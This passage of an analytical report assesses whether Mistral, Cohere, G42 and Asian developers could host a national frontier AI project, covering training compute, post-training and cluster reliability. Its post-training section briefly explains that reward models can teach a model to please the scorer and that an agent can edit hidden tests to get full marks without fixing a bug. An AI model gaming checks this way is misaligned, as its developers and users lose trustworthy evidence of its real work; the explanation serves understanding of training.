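| Technology Innovation Institute, UAE | Falcon 180B, Sept 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | up to 4,096 A100 | 7 million chip-hours | 3.8 × 10²⁴, estimated | model card |
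| SK Telecom, South Korea | A.X K1, Dec 2025 | 519 billion / 33 billion | 10 trillion | – | – | 2.0 × 10²⁴, estimated | technical report |
| LG AI Research, South Korea | EXAONE 4.0, July 2025 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | – | – | 2.7 × 10²⁴, disclosed | technical report |
| Upstage, South Korea | Solar Open, Dec 2025 | 102 billion / 12 billion | 19.7 trillion | B200 | – | 1.4 × 10²⁴, estimated | model card |
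| Preferred Networks, Japan | PLaMo-100B, 2024 | 100 billion | 2 trillion | H100 | – | 1.2 × 10²⁴, estimated | technical report |
| SB Intuitions (SoftBank), Japan | Sarashina2, 2024 | 70 billion | – | – | – | – | model card |
| Sarvam, India | Sarvam 105B, Feb 2026 | 105 billion / 10 billion | 12 trillion | H100 | – | 7 × 10²³, estimated | launch post |
| Apertus (ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre) | Apertus 70B, Sept 2025 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 4,096 GH200 | 6 million chip-hours | 6.7 × 10²⁴, disclosed | technical report |

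Every row except Mistral's dates from February 2026 or earlier, and the Korean firms especially have had time to train something larger since. But a newer model does not always take more compute to train. LG's K-EXAONE has 236 billion parameters but activates only 23 billion of them per token, and training it on about 11 trillion tokens took less compute than training the older, smaller EXAONE 4.0. Cohere's Command A+ activates 25 billion parameters, while Command A activates all 111 billion, so Command A+ would have needed more than four times as much training text to use more compute.

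Parameter counts can also overstate the scale of from-scratch training. SoftBank's largest Sarashina model has roughly 460 billion parameters, but its developers built it by copying parts of their own 70-billion-parameter model eight times and training the result further. They did all the work themselves, but the model they trained from scratch was the much smaller one.

Sakana AI has no row because it became known for merging and combining other developers' models. Aleph Alpha's row records its 2022 training run for Luminous. The company trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 2024 and then, for commercial reasons, stopped competing on general models. Some of the people who trained Luminous may still work there, but a government could not treat the 2022 run as evidence of the company's current capacity.

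Falcon 180B and Apertus each used more compute than DeepSeek V3, but neither came near its results. Falcon came out more than a year before V3, when training methods were worse. Apertus came out nine months after V3 and used twice the compute, but its developers deliberately trained only on openly available data and removed text from websites that had opted out. They also did far less post-training than a commercial developer would. Even so, both cases suggest that a government can pay for the chips and still not get a competitive model.

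The table also shows that most of these developers began pre-training from scratch only recently. SK Telecom, Upstage and Sarvam all published models based on other firms' weights before training the ones listed. Sarvam's May 2025 flagship was a fine-tuned Mistral model, and its own 105-billion-parameter model followed nine months later. The Korean government pushed its entrants towards training from scratch by requiring home-trained models. Most of these firms have only one large run on record, which is too few to rule out luck.

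### Mistral's sequence

Mistral has released the longest series of models pre-trained from scratch outside the United States and China. According to its news archive, it released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, a few months after the company's founding. Mixtral followed in December and was one of the first good open models to use a mixture of experts, with 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters active on each token. The company released Mistral Large in February 2024 without publishing the weights. It published a larger Mixtral in April, with 39 billion of 141 billion parameters active, and released Large 2 in July, with all 123 billion parameters active.

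Mistral then went more than sixteen months without releasing a new flagship model. It kept publishing smaller models, including Small 3 in January 2025 and Medium 3 in May, along with tools for coding, speech and reading documents. Its next flagship, Large 3, came out in December 2025. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, and it has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active.

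Mistral released Large 4 in public preview on 6 October 2026. According to its launch post, the company trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Mistral's documentation lists 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active (Artificial Analysis lists 52 billion), and a separate component of 1.6 billion parameters for reading images. A large share of the training data was multilingual and covered more than 160 languages. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral had published the weights by 29 October, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

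Mistral had lacked the computing power to release flagship models more often, its chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. The company bought the chips for Large 4 with its Series B funding, raised in June 2024. Chips bought with the Series C money, raised in September 2025, were only due to arrive in the weeks after Large 4's October launch, more than a year after the round closed. If the €3 billion that Mistral raised in September 2026 takes as long to become working machines, most of them will arrive in late 2027. The Tribune reported Mistral's description of Large 4 as the first milestone of the 2026 round, although the chips were bought with money raised two years earlier.

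### How much compute Large 4 used

Mistral's chip count and the reported two months allow an estimate. Each Blackwell chip in Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the most that the cluster could have done is:

3,800 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations

No training run gets near its chips' peak speed, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. At 30 to 40% of peak, the total would be 1.5 to 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

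Other runs support that range. DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 implies about 2.8 million chip-hours, on chips that peak at about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. V3 needed 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 33% of what those chips could have done in that time. The same calculation gives about 31% for Apertus. Apertus used slightly more chip-hours than Large 4 (6 million against roughly 5.5 million), so most of the difference in compute between them comes from newer chips.

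An estimate based on token counts is lower. With 49 billion active parameters, a run of 1.5 to 2.0 × 10²⁵ operations would have processed 50 to 67 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, and DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion. Mistral might have used more tokens than Alibaba to cover images and 160 languages, but the two months may equally include restarts, test runs or early post-training. With 36 trillion tokens, the run would have needed about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The true figure is probably between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵, and more likely in the lower half of that range.

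This puts Large 4 close to a legal threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, according to the Commission guidelines that PPC Land (2025) reproduces. The Act counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as pre-training. If Mistral used the whole cluster for the three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, that could have increased the total by up to a third, so Large 4 has very probably crossed the threshold.

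This threshold, too, is fixed while the frontier moves. Bertuzzi (2026) pointed out in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it dates from 2023 and that tens of models were about to pass it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so Mistral's largest known run matches what OpenAI did more than three years earlier. Large 4 is nonetheless a far better model than GPT-4, because everyone's data, designs and post-training have improved. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 25 to 50 times the figure for Large 4. Much of Grok 4's total was used for reinforcement learning, so the gap in pre-training alone is smaller, though still more than tenfold.

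Epoch once estimated, from sparse evidence, that Mistral Large 2 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If that was right, Mistral's largest training run did not grow between July 2024 and October 2026. The estimate may well have been too high, and Mistral could resolve the question by publishing its compute figures.

### Efficiency or a lack of chips

Mistral presents the small cluster as proof of skill. Lample told Journal du Net that most Chinese laboratories use two to three times as many chips as Mistral, and that the largest rivals use between several hundred thousand and a million. Pierre Stock, the company's vice-president for science, said proprietary techniques let Mistral get equal or better results with much less compute.

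Public scores do not support this when Mistral is compared with the Chinese developers. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, scored 42 on Artificial Analysis' index, four points above the preview of Mistral's Large 4, according to Tom's Hardware. To match the compute of Mistral's run, Z.ai would have had to train its model on 2.7 times as many tokens, or nearly 100 trillion if Mistral used 36 trillion. That is very unlikely, so Z.ai almost certainly got a higher score with less compute in its final run.

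The comparison is somewhat unfair to Mistral. Small models like GLM-5.3-Flash are usually trained on a larger sibling's outputs, and their compute totals exclude the compute used to train the sibling. Mistral says it relied on distillation much less than its competitors. The index is also mostly in English, so it doesn't reflect the compute Mistral used on 160 languages. These factors could explain a difference of a few points, but even allowing for them, the comparison doesn't show that Mistral is unusually efficient.

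Mistral's executives also describe the small cluster as a constraint. Stock said that the ability to scale makes the difference in training, and that it depends on computing power. Mistral is aiming for a gigawatt of data centres, while its training cluster draws about 10 megawatts, and it would not be doing so if it thought small runs were better. The size of the run therefore mainly reflects a lack of chips. The result is still impressive for a run of this size, since Apertus had as many chip-hours and produced a much weaker model.

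### From 4,000 chips to 100,000

A government considering Mistral as a host would want to know whether a good training run on 3,800 chips predicts a good one on 100,000. Some of the skill certainly transfers, because data-cleaning tools, the habit of testing ideas at several small sizes and the judgement about which experiments to believe are much the same at any scale.

However, forecasts become less accurate as they extrapolate to more compute. In the curve L = L₀ + a·C^(−b), suppose a team measures b as 0.15 when the true value is 0.12. If it triples its compute, the part of the error that training can remove will be 3% higher than forecast, which the team might not notice. If it multiplies compute by thirty, the gap grows to 11%, and the team has spent a year's budget on a disappointing model. A team can measure b more precisely only by running larger experiments, and Mistral has not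 had enough chips to run them.

Data also becomes a problem. By a common rule, the optimal number of training tokens grows with the square root of compute, so thirty times the compute would require five to six times as many tokens, or about 200 trillion instead of 36 trillion. Epoch AI has estimated the whole stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens, much of it poor. A laboratory at that scale has to generate a lot of its own training text, and none of the developers in the table has shown it can do so in such quantities.

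Other laboratories have had mixed results in scaling up. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 chips in 2024. The next year it announced a far larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, then postponed it and moved on to a new line of models. Meta had more money, chips and experience than any candidate host. The Technology Innovation Institute used 4,096 chips for Falcon 180B in 2023, then turned to smaller models. By contrast, xAI was training on about 100,000 chips less than two years after its founding. It had Elon Musk's money and had recruited people who had worked on large models at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A host firm could try to follow xAI, though it would have to hire from the same American companies.

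Growing gradually is safer but slow. If the training runs for Large 3 and Large 4 lasted about equally long, newer and more numerous chips roughly tripled Mistral's training compute in ten months. Three more increases of that size at the same pace would multiply its compute by 27 and bring it to around Grok 4's total in the spring of 2029. By then, training at the frontier would cost six to 23 times as much as it does now if costs grow at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski estimate.

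A good result at 4,000 chips is decent evidence that a team could handle 10,000 or 15,000, but weak evidence that it could handle 100,000. Mistral's next test is close. The chips funded by its Series C round are arriving, and in October the company told Journal du Net that a major update would follow within two months and serve as the foundation for its later models.

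## Post-training outside the United States and China

Post-training is partly a separate skill from pre-training, because a firm can post-train someone else's base well or its own base badly.

### How it works

Post-training usually starts with examples that pair a prompt with a good answer. The model learns to reproduce the answers through next-token prediction, as in pre-training. Specialists write some of the answers, and stronger models generate many more. For EXAONE Deep, a set of reasoning models from March 2025, LG AI Research used 1.6 million examples containing about 12 billion tokens. Training the 32-billion-parameter version on them once takes about 2.3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 0.2% of what its pre-training took.

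Next comes preference data. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same question, and the developer trains a reward model to score answers so that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. The main model then learns to write answers that score highly. This suits tone and helpfulness, for which nobody can write down a rule, but it can also teach a model to please the scorer.

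For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer, and reinforcement learning favours the attempts that score above average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts at a problem are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The developer therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves.

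An agent, a model that acts through software tools, also needs environments to train in. An environment might contain a copy of a company's code with a known bug, a command line, and hidden tests that check the repair. Engineers have to make it reset to the same state thousands of times and block shortcuts, since a model that learns to edit the tests gets full marks without fixing the bug.

Long tasks are harder still, because an agent may take hundreds of steps and receive a single reward at the end, which reveals little about which steps mattered. They also take more compute. Sixteen attempts of 200,000 tokens each use 3.2 million tokens for one task, compared with 16,000 for a question with 1,000-token answers.

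Post-training takes a growing share of compute, partly because tasks are getting longer. DeepSeek said R1's reinforcement learning cost $294,000, about 5% of its figure for the base model. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. In March 2026 the American coding-tool company Cursor put the share at about three quarters for a model it had built on another developer's base. These are companies' own figures for very different models, but the upward trend is clear.

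Developers publish less about post-training than about pre-training. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can see its architecture, but not the tasks, checks and expert answers used in post-training. Even DeepSeek, which described R1's method in detail, did not release the training data. A firm that relied heavily on a rival's model has another reason not to disclose its methods. When Mistral launched the preview of Large 4, it promised to share its post-training method before releasing the weights, but it doesn't appear to have published a technical report since.

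### Mistral's three weeks

Mistral had already used reinforcement learning on a smaller model. In June 2025 it published a paper on Magistral, which it trained from its Medium 3 model without examples from any existing reasoning model. The training raised accuracy on a set of American competition mathematics problems from 27% to 74%. But Large 3, its December 2025 flagship, launched in the non-reasoning category of a public leaderboard, so Large 4 was the company's first use of this kind of training at full size.

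Large 4 also offers something close to a natural experiment on the effect of post-training. Mistral opened the preview on 6 October while the model's reinforcement learning run was "still in flight", as the company put it in ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. The version it released later that month had the same size and pre-training, so the three extra weeks of post-training should account for nearly all of the difference between the two.

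On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on completing command-line tasks, Mistral Large 4's score rose from 28% to 41%, one point above Z.ai's GLM-5.3. The model also used 30% fewer output tokens, according to Mistral. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*, a test of the preview, had concluded that coding would certainly not be the model's strong point, but by the end of October Mistral was advertising it as the best open model for coding.

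The released version scored only one point higher than the preview on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up a tenth of version 5 of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so a thirteen-point gain on that test would add about 1.3 points to the total. That gain alone could explain the entire rise, with no net improvement in science, office work or general knowledge.

The starting point is also uncertain, because Mistral measured the 28% itself. Journal du Net gives the preview 22.7% without stating who ran the test, which would make the gain eighteen points. Another of Mistral's October figures looks too high. The company gave the preview 49.8% on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, which is the plain average of the three test results Mistral listed, including Terminal-Bench. The released version scored 48%, although a gain of thirteen points on one of the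 three tests should have raised the average by about four. Three weeks of training is unlikely to have made the model much worse at the other two. Either Mistral's own measurements overstated the preview's performance or the index changed in between.

The episode is good evidence that Mistral can improve a chosen skill quickly on a small cluster, but weak evidence of anything broader, because Mistral chose what to train on and outsiders can't tell how closely the practice tasks resembled the test. Private tests are more informative. On FrontierCode 2.0, whose questions the American company Cognition keeps private, Large 4 scored 19.7% against 19.3% for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The 0.4-point lead means little, but scoring level with DeepSeek is a real achievement for the smaller laboratory. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 in 64% of cases and to Claude Opus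 5.5 in 22%.

Mistral's scientists told Journal du Net that the gains came from new reinforcement learning algorithms and a system that generates hundreds of thousands of sandboxes (isolated practice environments). The company says customers can use the same training environment through its Forge product. If so, Mistral can sell its internal training tools, which few other candidates could do.

### What the other firms have published

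Cohere describes its post-training most fully in its 2025 report on Command A. The company trained separate copies of the model on different skills, merged them by averaging their parameters, and finished by alternating between training on preference data and reinforcement learning. Training separate copies lets small teams work in parallel. However, the reinforcement learning relied mainly on a reward model trained on preferences, and the report contains much less evidence of training on long tasks in simulated workplaces.

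In Abu Dhabi, MBZUAI made K2 Think by post-training a base model from Alibaba. It first trained the model on reasoning examples generated by a Chinese company's model, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The finished system plans before answering and picks the best of several attempts. MBZUAI reported a score of 91% on the 2024 edition of the mathematics competition Mistral used to test Magistral. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon found that 87 of the 173 problems in another of the tests were also in the training data. The method may still be useful, but part of the published result reflects memorisation.

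The Korean firms have published more original methods. For EXAONE 4.0, in July 2025, LG rewarded the model for checkable answers in mathematics, code, science and instruction-following. Its algorithm drops problems that the model always solves but keeps those it always fails, and compares each attempt with the average across many problems. Failures therefore still affect training, which addresses the weakness in the eight-attempt example above. LG's later K-EXAONE also trained in simulated tool-use environments. By LG's count, it solved about 49% of the software bugs in a standard test, when the best American models solved about 80%. Upstage's report on Solar Open describes running attempts, scoring and parameter updates as separate processes so that none has to wait for the others. SK Telecom's report on A.X K1 describes a way to switch long reasoning on and off within one model.

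Developers rarely name the companies that supply their expert data and environments, and the best-known suppliers are American. Reuters reported in 2024 that Invisible Technologies, an American firm, provided human trainers for Cohere. Mistral built its first coding-agent model, Devstral, with the American start-up All Hands AI. Surge, also an American data company, ran the blind code comparisons for Mistral's Large 4, but Mistral doesn't name it as a supplier of training data. Korea has built up a larger domestic supply. Upstage's partners in the government programme include the language-data company Flitto, and SK Telecom's include the data-labelling company Selectstar.

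Most of these firms could not afford to buy environments at the American leaders' scale. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year, about a third of Mistral's record funding round. The only affordable option is probably to generate environments automatically, as Mistral says it does. This works best for code and mathematics, where software can check the result, and less well for law or medicine.

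### A good post-trainer on someone else's base

Cursor's Composer 2, from March 2026, is a useful test of how far post-training can take a firm. Cursor started with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, trained it on more text, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Cursor reported a score of about 62% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, compared with the 51% Moonshot had reported for K2.5, though the two companies ran the test with different tools.

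Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute used to train its model went into the base model, K2.5. Given Epoch AI's estimate for K2.5, Cursor would have used about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations of its own, which is within the range estimated for Mistral's entire Large 4 training run. Using that much compute productively takes a skill that several developers training models from scratch have not shown.

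A firm that post-trains another developer's model still lacks the frontier capacity a national project needs. Reinforcement learning improves how a model uses its knowledge but adds little new knowledge, so the base model limits the result. The firm also depends on its supplier's next release. Artificial Analysis listed Kimi K3.1 Pro as the top open-weights model on 27 October, when Moonshot had not yet published the weights. If Moonshot had withheld them, a firm in Cursor's position would have had to continue with an older base or find a weaker one. It also could not easily remove something the original developer had trained into the model, which matters for a defence ministry using a Chinese base.

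A firm that post-trains another company's open weights keeps the weights it has already downloaded, so losing its supplier would hurt it gradually. A government could reasonably pair such a firm with one that pre-trains well. If the government chose the post-training firm as the only host, the project would have nobody who could make the next base model.

### Relying on stronger foreign models

Even a firm that pre-trains its own base model may depend on foreign models for post-training, most obviously through distillation. Besides supplying answers to copy, a stronger model can write practice tasks, judge which of two answers is better, or grade work that no program can check. Each use reduces what the firm spends on human experts.

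Mistral's claim to have distilled much less than its competitors is hard to interpret, because Journal du Net's article explains distillation as training a small model on a large one so that the small model is cheaper to run, which differs from learning from a rival's model. The claim also doesn't rule out some distillation by Mistral.

The other dependence is on AI coding agents, which now write and run much of a laboratory's experimental code. In *The Moonshot*, an essay from the days after the June shutdown, Anton Leicht (2026) argues that followers will lose both kinds of help. If the US government keeps the best models for itself and a few chosen buyers, nobody else can distil them or even observe what they do. American laboratories will use their best agents internally while everyone else gets weaker ones, so the leaders' advantage will compound. Leicht concludes that fast followers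 "might become less and less feasible" as frontier AI grows more important.

Anthropic restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing rival frontier models, according to Leicht, and it kept Mythos 5 from the general public even before the government intervened. Leicht proposes that a national project set aside $3 billion for foreign AI agents over its first eighteen months, roughly the size of Mistral's last funding round. He thinks the project could find a seller, perhaps an American company that wants to look friendlier than a competitor, and suggests offering to run the agents on the project's own chips.

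The evidence against him on distillation is fairly good. Magistral's gains came from reinforcement learning alone, and American developers have returned to selling strong models abroad since July. Followers can also learn from published Chinese models, although this helps less than it seems to. If Chinese developers gain from distilling American models, losing access to those models would slow them too, and would later slow a French firm that relied on their work.

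The argument about agents is harder to settle because it depends on how much they speed up research. If agents speed up the leader's research by a factor of s and the follower's by a factor of f, the follower falls a further 12 × (1 − f/s) months behind each year. With hypothetical speed-ups of 1.5 and 1.3, it loses 1.6 months a year, which extra money might offset. With speed-ups of 3 and 1.5, it loses six months a year, and no plausible budget would make that up for long.

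Leicht may also underrate what followers already have. Mistral has sold its own cloud coding agents since spring 2026, and could use Large 4 or GLM-5.3 in its own laboratory without anyone's permission. These are well behind the best American tools (Journal du Net's table gives GPT-6 Astra about 60% on Terminal-Bench 4.0), but Mistral would still have agents, though weaker ones, if it lost American access. For a potential host, the rise to 41% may therefore matter more inside the company than on any public ranking, because it improves the laboratory's fallback.

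## Building and running a large training cluster

Pre-training and post-training both need thousands of chips to work as one machine for weeks. A firm with excellent researchers may have very few engineers who can keep such a machine running.

### What cluster integration involves

A cluster first needs power and cooling. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips at up to 700 watts each, so the chips alone drew up to about 11.5 megawatts. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a data centre's demand can change instantly by tens of megawatts when all the chips pause together to save training progress, which strains the local grid. Training also ran 1–2% slower around midday, because the chips run at lower speeds when they are hot.

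The network matters because the chips must exchange results in every training step before any of them can go on. Within a step, they work on different text or different parts of the model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta cluster of about 100,000 chips that spans several buildings. Data takes thirty times as long to start arriving from another building as from the same rack, so engineers divide the work so that the chips that exchange the most data sit closest together.

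Storage has to supply the training text and save checkpoints, the copies from which a run can restart. A full checkpoint of the Llama 3 run was at most about 65 terabytes (up to 4 gigabytes for each of 16,384 chips). Meta's 7,500 storage servers could write that in roughly half a minute. A scheduler assigns chips to jobs and keeps a few in reserve. Without reserves, finding replacements for broken chips in the 100,000-chip cluster took up to five minutes.

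Finding the fault is often the hardest part. One broken link can leave thousands of chips waiting without an error message, and one slow chip slows all the others. Meta's engineers wrote a tool that collects data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds and identifies the one the rest are waiting for. When they deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs on hundreds of chips, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

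Some defective chips keep running but return wrong numbers. During a run on about 32,000 chips, Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by these silent errors to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly became enormous. Google estimated that silent errors occur every week or two when it trains its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

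### How often a large run stops

Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of pre-training on 16,384 chips, about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78% of them. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training.

That works out at one interruption for every 2,100 days that a chip runs. The table applies the same rate to other cluster sizes.

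| Chips | Example | Interruptions a day | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,800 | Mistral Large 4 | 1.8 | 13 hours |
| 13,800 | Mistral's 2026 chip order | 6.5 | 3.7 hours |
| 16,384 | Llama 3 | 7.8 | 3.1 hours |
| 100,000 | a very large run | 47 | 30 minutes |

Each interruption costs the restart time plus the work done since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces the lost work but takes time itself. If failures come M minutes apart, a restart takes R minutes and a checkpoint takes δ minutes to write, the best interval between checkpoints is roughly √(2δM), and the share of time lost is roughly

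R/M + √(2δ/M)

With half-minute checkpoints and ten-minute restarts, a run on 3,800 chips loses about 5% of its time and a run on 100,000 loses about half. The formula behind these estimates is only a rough guide when the losses are that large, but Meta's figures at that size are similar. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and up to ten minutes for each restart, which leaves as little as eight minutes in every 18, or 44%, for training.

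A failure every 18 minutes is 80 a day, well above the 47 in the table. Older or worse hardware doesn't easily explain the extra failures, since Meta's 32,000-chip run had a lower failure rate than Llama 3, equivalent to about 29 a day on 100,000 chips if each server held eight chips. Failures may therefore grow faster than the number of chips, perhaps because a cluster spread over several buildings has more network equipment that can break. Restarts also take longer on larger clusters. Setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000.

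Meta divided the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with a complete copy of the model and its own share of the text. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the repaired group then copies the current state of the model from the others. This cut the stall to three minutes and raised useful training time to 80%. Meta tested the effect on model quality with only 256 chips, so its conclusion that quality doesn't suffer at full size is an extrapolation.

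A small team can restart failed jobs by hand when training on a few thousand chips. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained its Salamandra models on a new cluster, where faulty chips are more common, and staff had to resubmit the job manually after every interruption, according to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025). If an hour passes before each restart, a run on 3,800 chips loses about 11% of its time, which is tolerable. With the same delay on 100,000 chips, the next failure would usually come before anyone had restarted the job, and the run would make almost no progress.

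Engineers have far more published experience to draw on for training runs of about 10,000 chips than for runs of 100,000. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes how the Chinese owner of TikTok kept a job on 9,600 chips doing useful training for 97% of a three-month period. *FailBench* (2026) provides a common test of eight recovery methods on seven ways of dividing up a training job.

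### Renting, owning, operating and hosting

A company can be involved with a large cluster in four ways, and its staff learn very different things from each.

| Arrangement | What the firm's own staff handle | Firms |
|---|---|---|
| Renting capacity | Training software, checkpoints, faults inside the job | Cohere; Mistral before 2026 |
| Owning chips in another firm's building | The above, plus network, storage, scheduling and repairs | Mistral now |
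| Operating its own site | The above, plus power and cooling | Alibaba; SK Telecom, with about a thousand chips in 2025 |
| Hosting a foreign laboratory's chips | Land, buildings, power and cooling | G42 at Stargate UAE |

The boundaries are loose, because a firm that owns its chips can still pay a contractor to integrate them, and a landlord can offer more than a building. A cloud provider can also do much of the work for a firm that rents. CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds With NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* describes the services the American cloud company supplied to Mistral, including scheduling software and detailed monitoring of every machine. A firm that has only trained on such a service has never had to build those systems.

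### Mistral

Mistral ran its models on Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave machines until it bought its own, according to Clubic's *Mistral obtient un financement de près d'un milliard d'euros*. It approved the plan for its own cluster in April 2025, and the first Nvidia racks arrived that July. According to Mistral, they were running customer workloads by February 2026, and the first outside customers followed in March. This was quick for a company that had never owned a large cluster.

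The chips are at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The French company Eclairion built the data centre and hosts the machines, though Mistral describes the site as its own. In March 2026 Mistral took out a bank loan to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips, which would bring its available computing power there to 44 MW (Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU NVIDIA*).

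The site is running, but the evidence up to November 2026 suggests it isn't full. It opened in autumn 2025, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI met un deuxième pied (et 1,2 milliard d’euros) dans l’infrastructure*. Clubic expected the new chips to be in service by the second quarter of 2026, and Techzine expected the second half of the year. In October Mistral told Journal du Net that the chips bought with its 2025 funding round were still weeks away. These may not be the chips bought with the loan, but Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips when it badly wanted more, so it probably didn't have another 13,800 ready.

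The published figures are roughly consistent if 44 MW is the capacity of the finished site. Mistral's training cluster has 3,800 chips and draws about 10 MW, or 2.6 kW per chip including supporting equipment. At that rate, those chips and the 13,800 on order would need about 46 MW. The total of 17,600 chips is also close to the 18,000 that LeMagIT gives for the site.

It is less clear who does the integration. Fluidstack, a British company that has moved to the United States, was to be the integrator at Bruyères-le-Châtel, not its operator. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Fluidstack had dropped out of a separate $10 billion project at Bosquel in northern France. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL mobilise 705 millions d’euros pour son data center* then reported that Fluidstack had left Mistral's site too, but used the French conditional, which journalists use for unconfirmed claims. This is not enough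 evidence to credit Mistral's engineers with all the integration work.

Mistral's record is still the best among the candidates outside China. At Meta's rate, the two-month run for Large 4 would have had about 110 interruptions, and Mistral finished it close enough to schedule to release a model. An interruption log like Meta's would show how much time Mistral lost and how often staff had to intervene. Since March, its engineers have also gained useful practice by keeping machines running for outside customers.

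Mistral's next big run could use the whole GB300 order. At 6.5 interruptions a day, the run would be a little easier to manage than the Llama 3 run, and the published methods should be enough. Mistral would need to automate most restarts if it hasn't already.

Mistral is targeting much more capacity, with 200 MW in Europe by the end of 2027 (The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center*) and 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, by 2030. A second site, at Borlänge in Sweden, is due to open in 2027. The Swedish company EcoDataCenter is building that campus, whose first phase is 250 MW, but Mistral's share of it is unclear. Mistral is also a partner in a 1.4 GW campus near Paris planned for 2028. As of August 2026, almost none of the promised gigawatt existed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*).

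At 2.6 kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts would power about 77,000 chips, but Mistral couldn't use them all for one training run. Some will serve its own customers, some belong to European companies that have paid in advance, and Microsoft has committed to use part of the capacity, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). If a third were left for training, Mistral would have about 25,000 chips at one or more sites.

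Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2, in the US, as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 MW. That is more than twenty times the planned capacity of Bruyères-le-Châtel and almost five times Mistral's target for the end of 2027. If Mistral reaches 1 GW on schedule in 2030, it will roughly match what xAI had at that one site in 2026, but Mistral's capacity will be spread over several countries. A government that wants a 100,000-chip training run would have to concentrate its money on one site, which Mistral's commercial plan doesn't require.

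### Cohere

Cohere rents its computing power. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million towards capacity at a new data centre in Canada, which CoreWeave was to operate. The announcement did not include the number of chips, so it is hard to judge how large a training run Cohere could do there. Its German backer, Schwarz Group, could also give it access to computing power in Germany.

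Renting computing capacity from CoreWeave is sensible for Cohere, which sells modest-sized models to banks and ministries. But it gives little evidence that Cohere can integrate a cluster itself, since CoreWeave's engineers do the repairs and may do much of the monitoring. It also makes Cohere a weaker safeguard against US government restrictions, because CoreWeave is an American company and must obey US orders even if the data centre is in Canada. Cohere could move to a Canadian or German operator, but that would take time, and its engineers would have to rebuild whatever CoreWeave had provided.

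### G42

Since 2023, G42 has paid for a series of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy, built by the American chipmaker Cerebras, and its subsidiary Inception trained the Jais models on them. The first was in California, and Cerebras operated it under US law. Cerebras makes processors the size of a dinner plate and designs its clusters so that users can treat many machines as one, without splitting the model by hand. G42's researchers gained experience training models on these systems, but Cerebras handled most of the integration, and much of what G42's engineers learned would not carry over to a cluster of tens of thousands of Nvidia chips.

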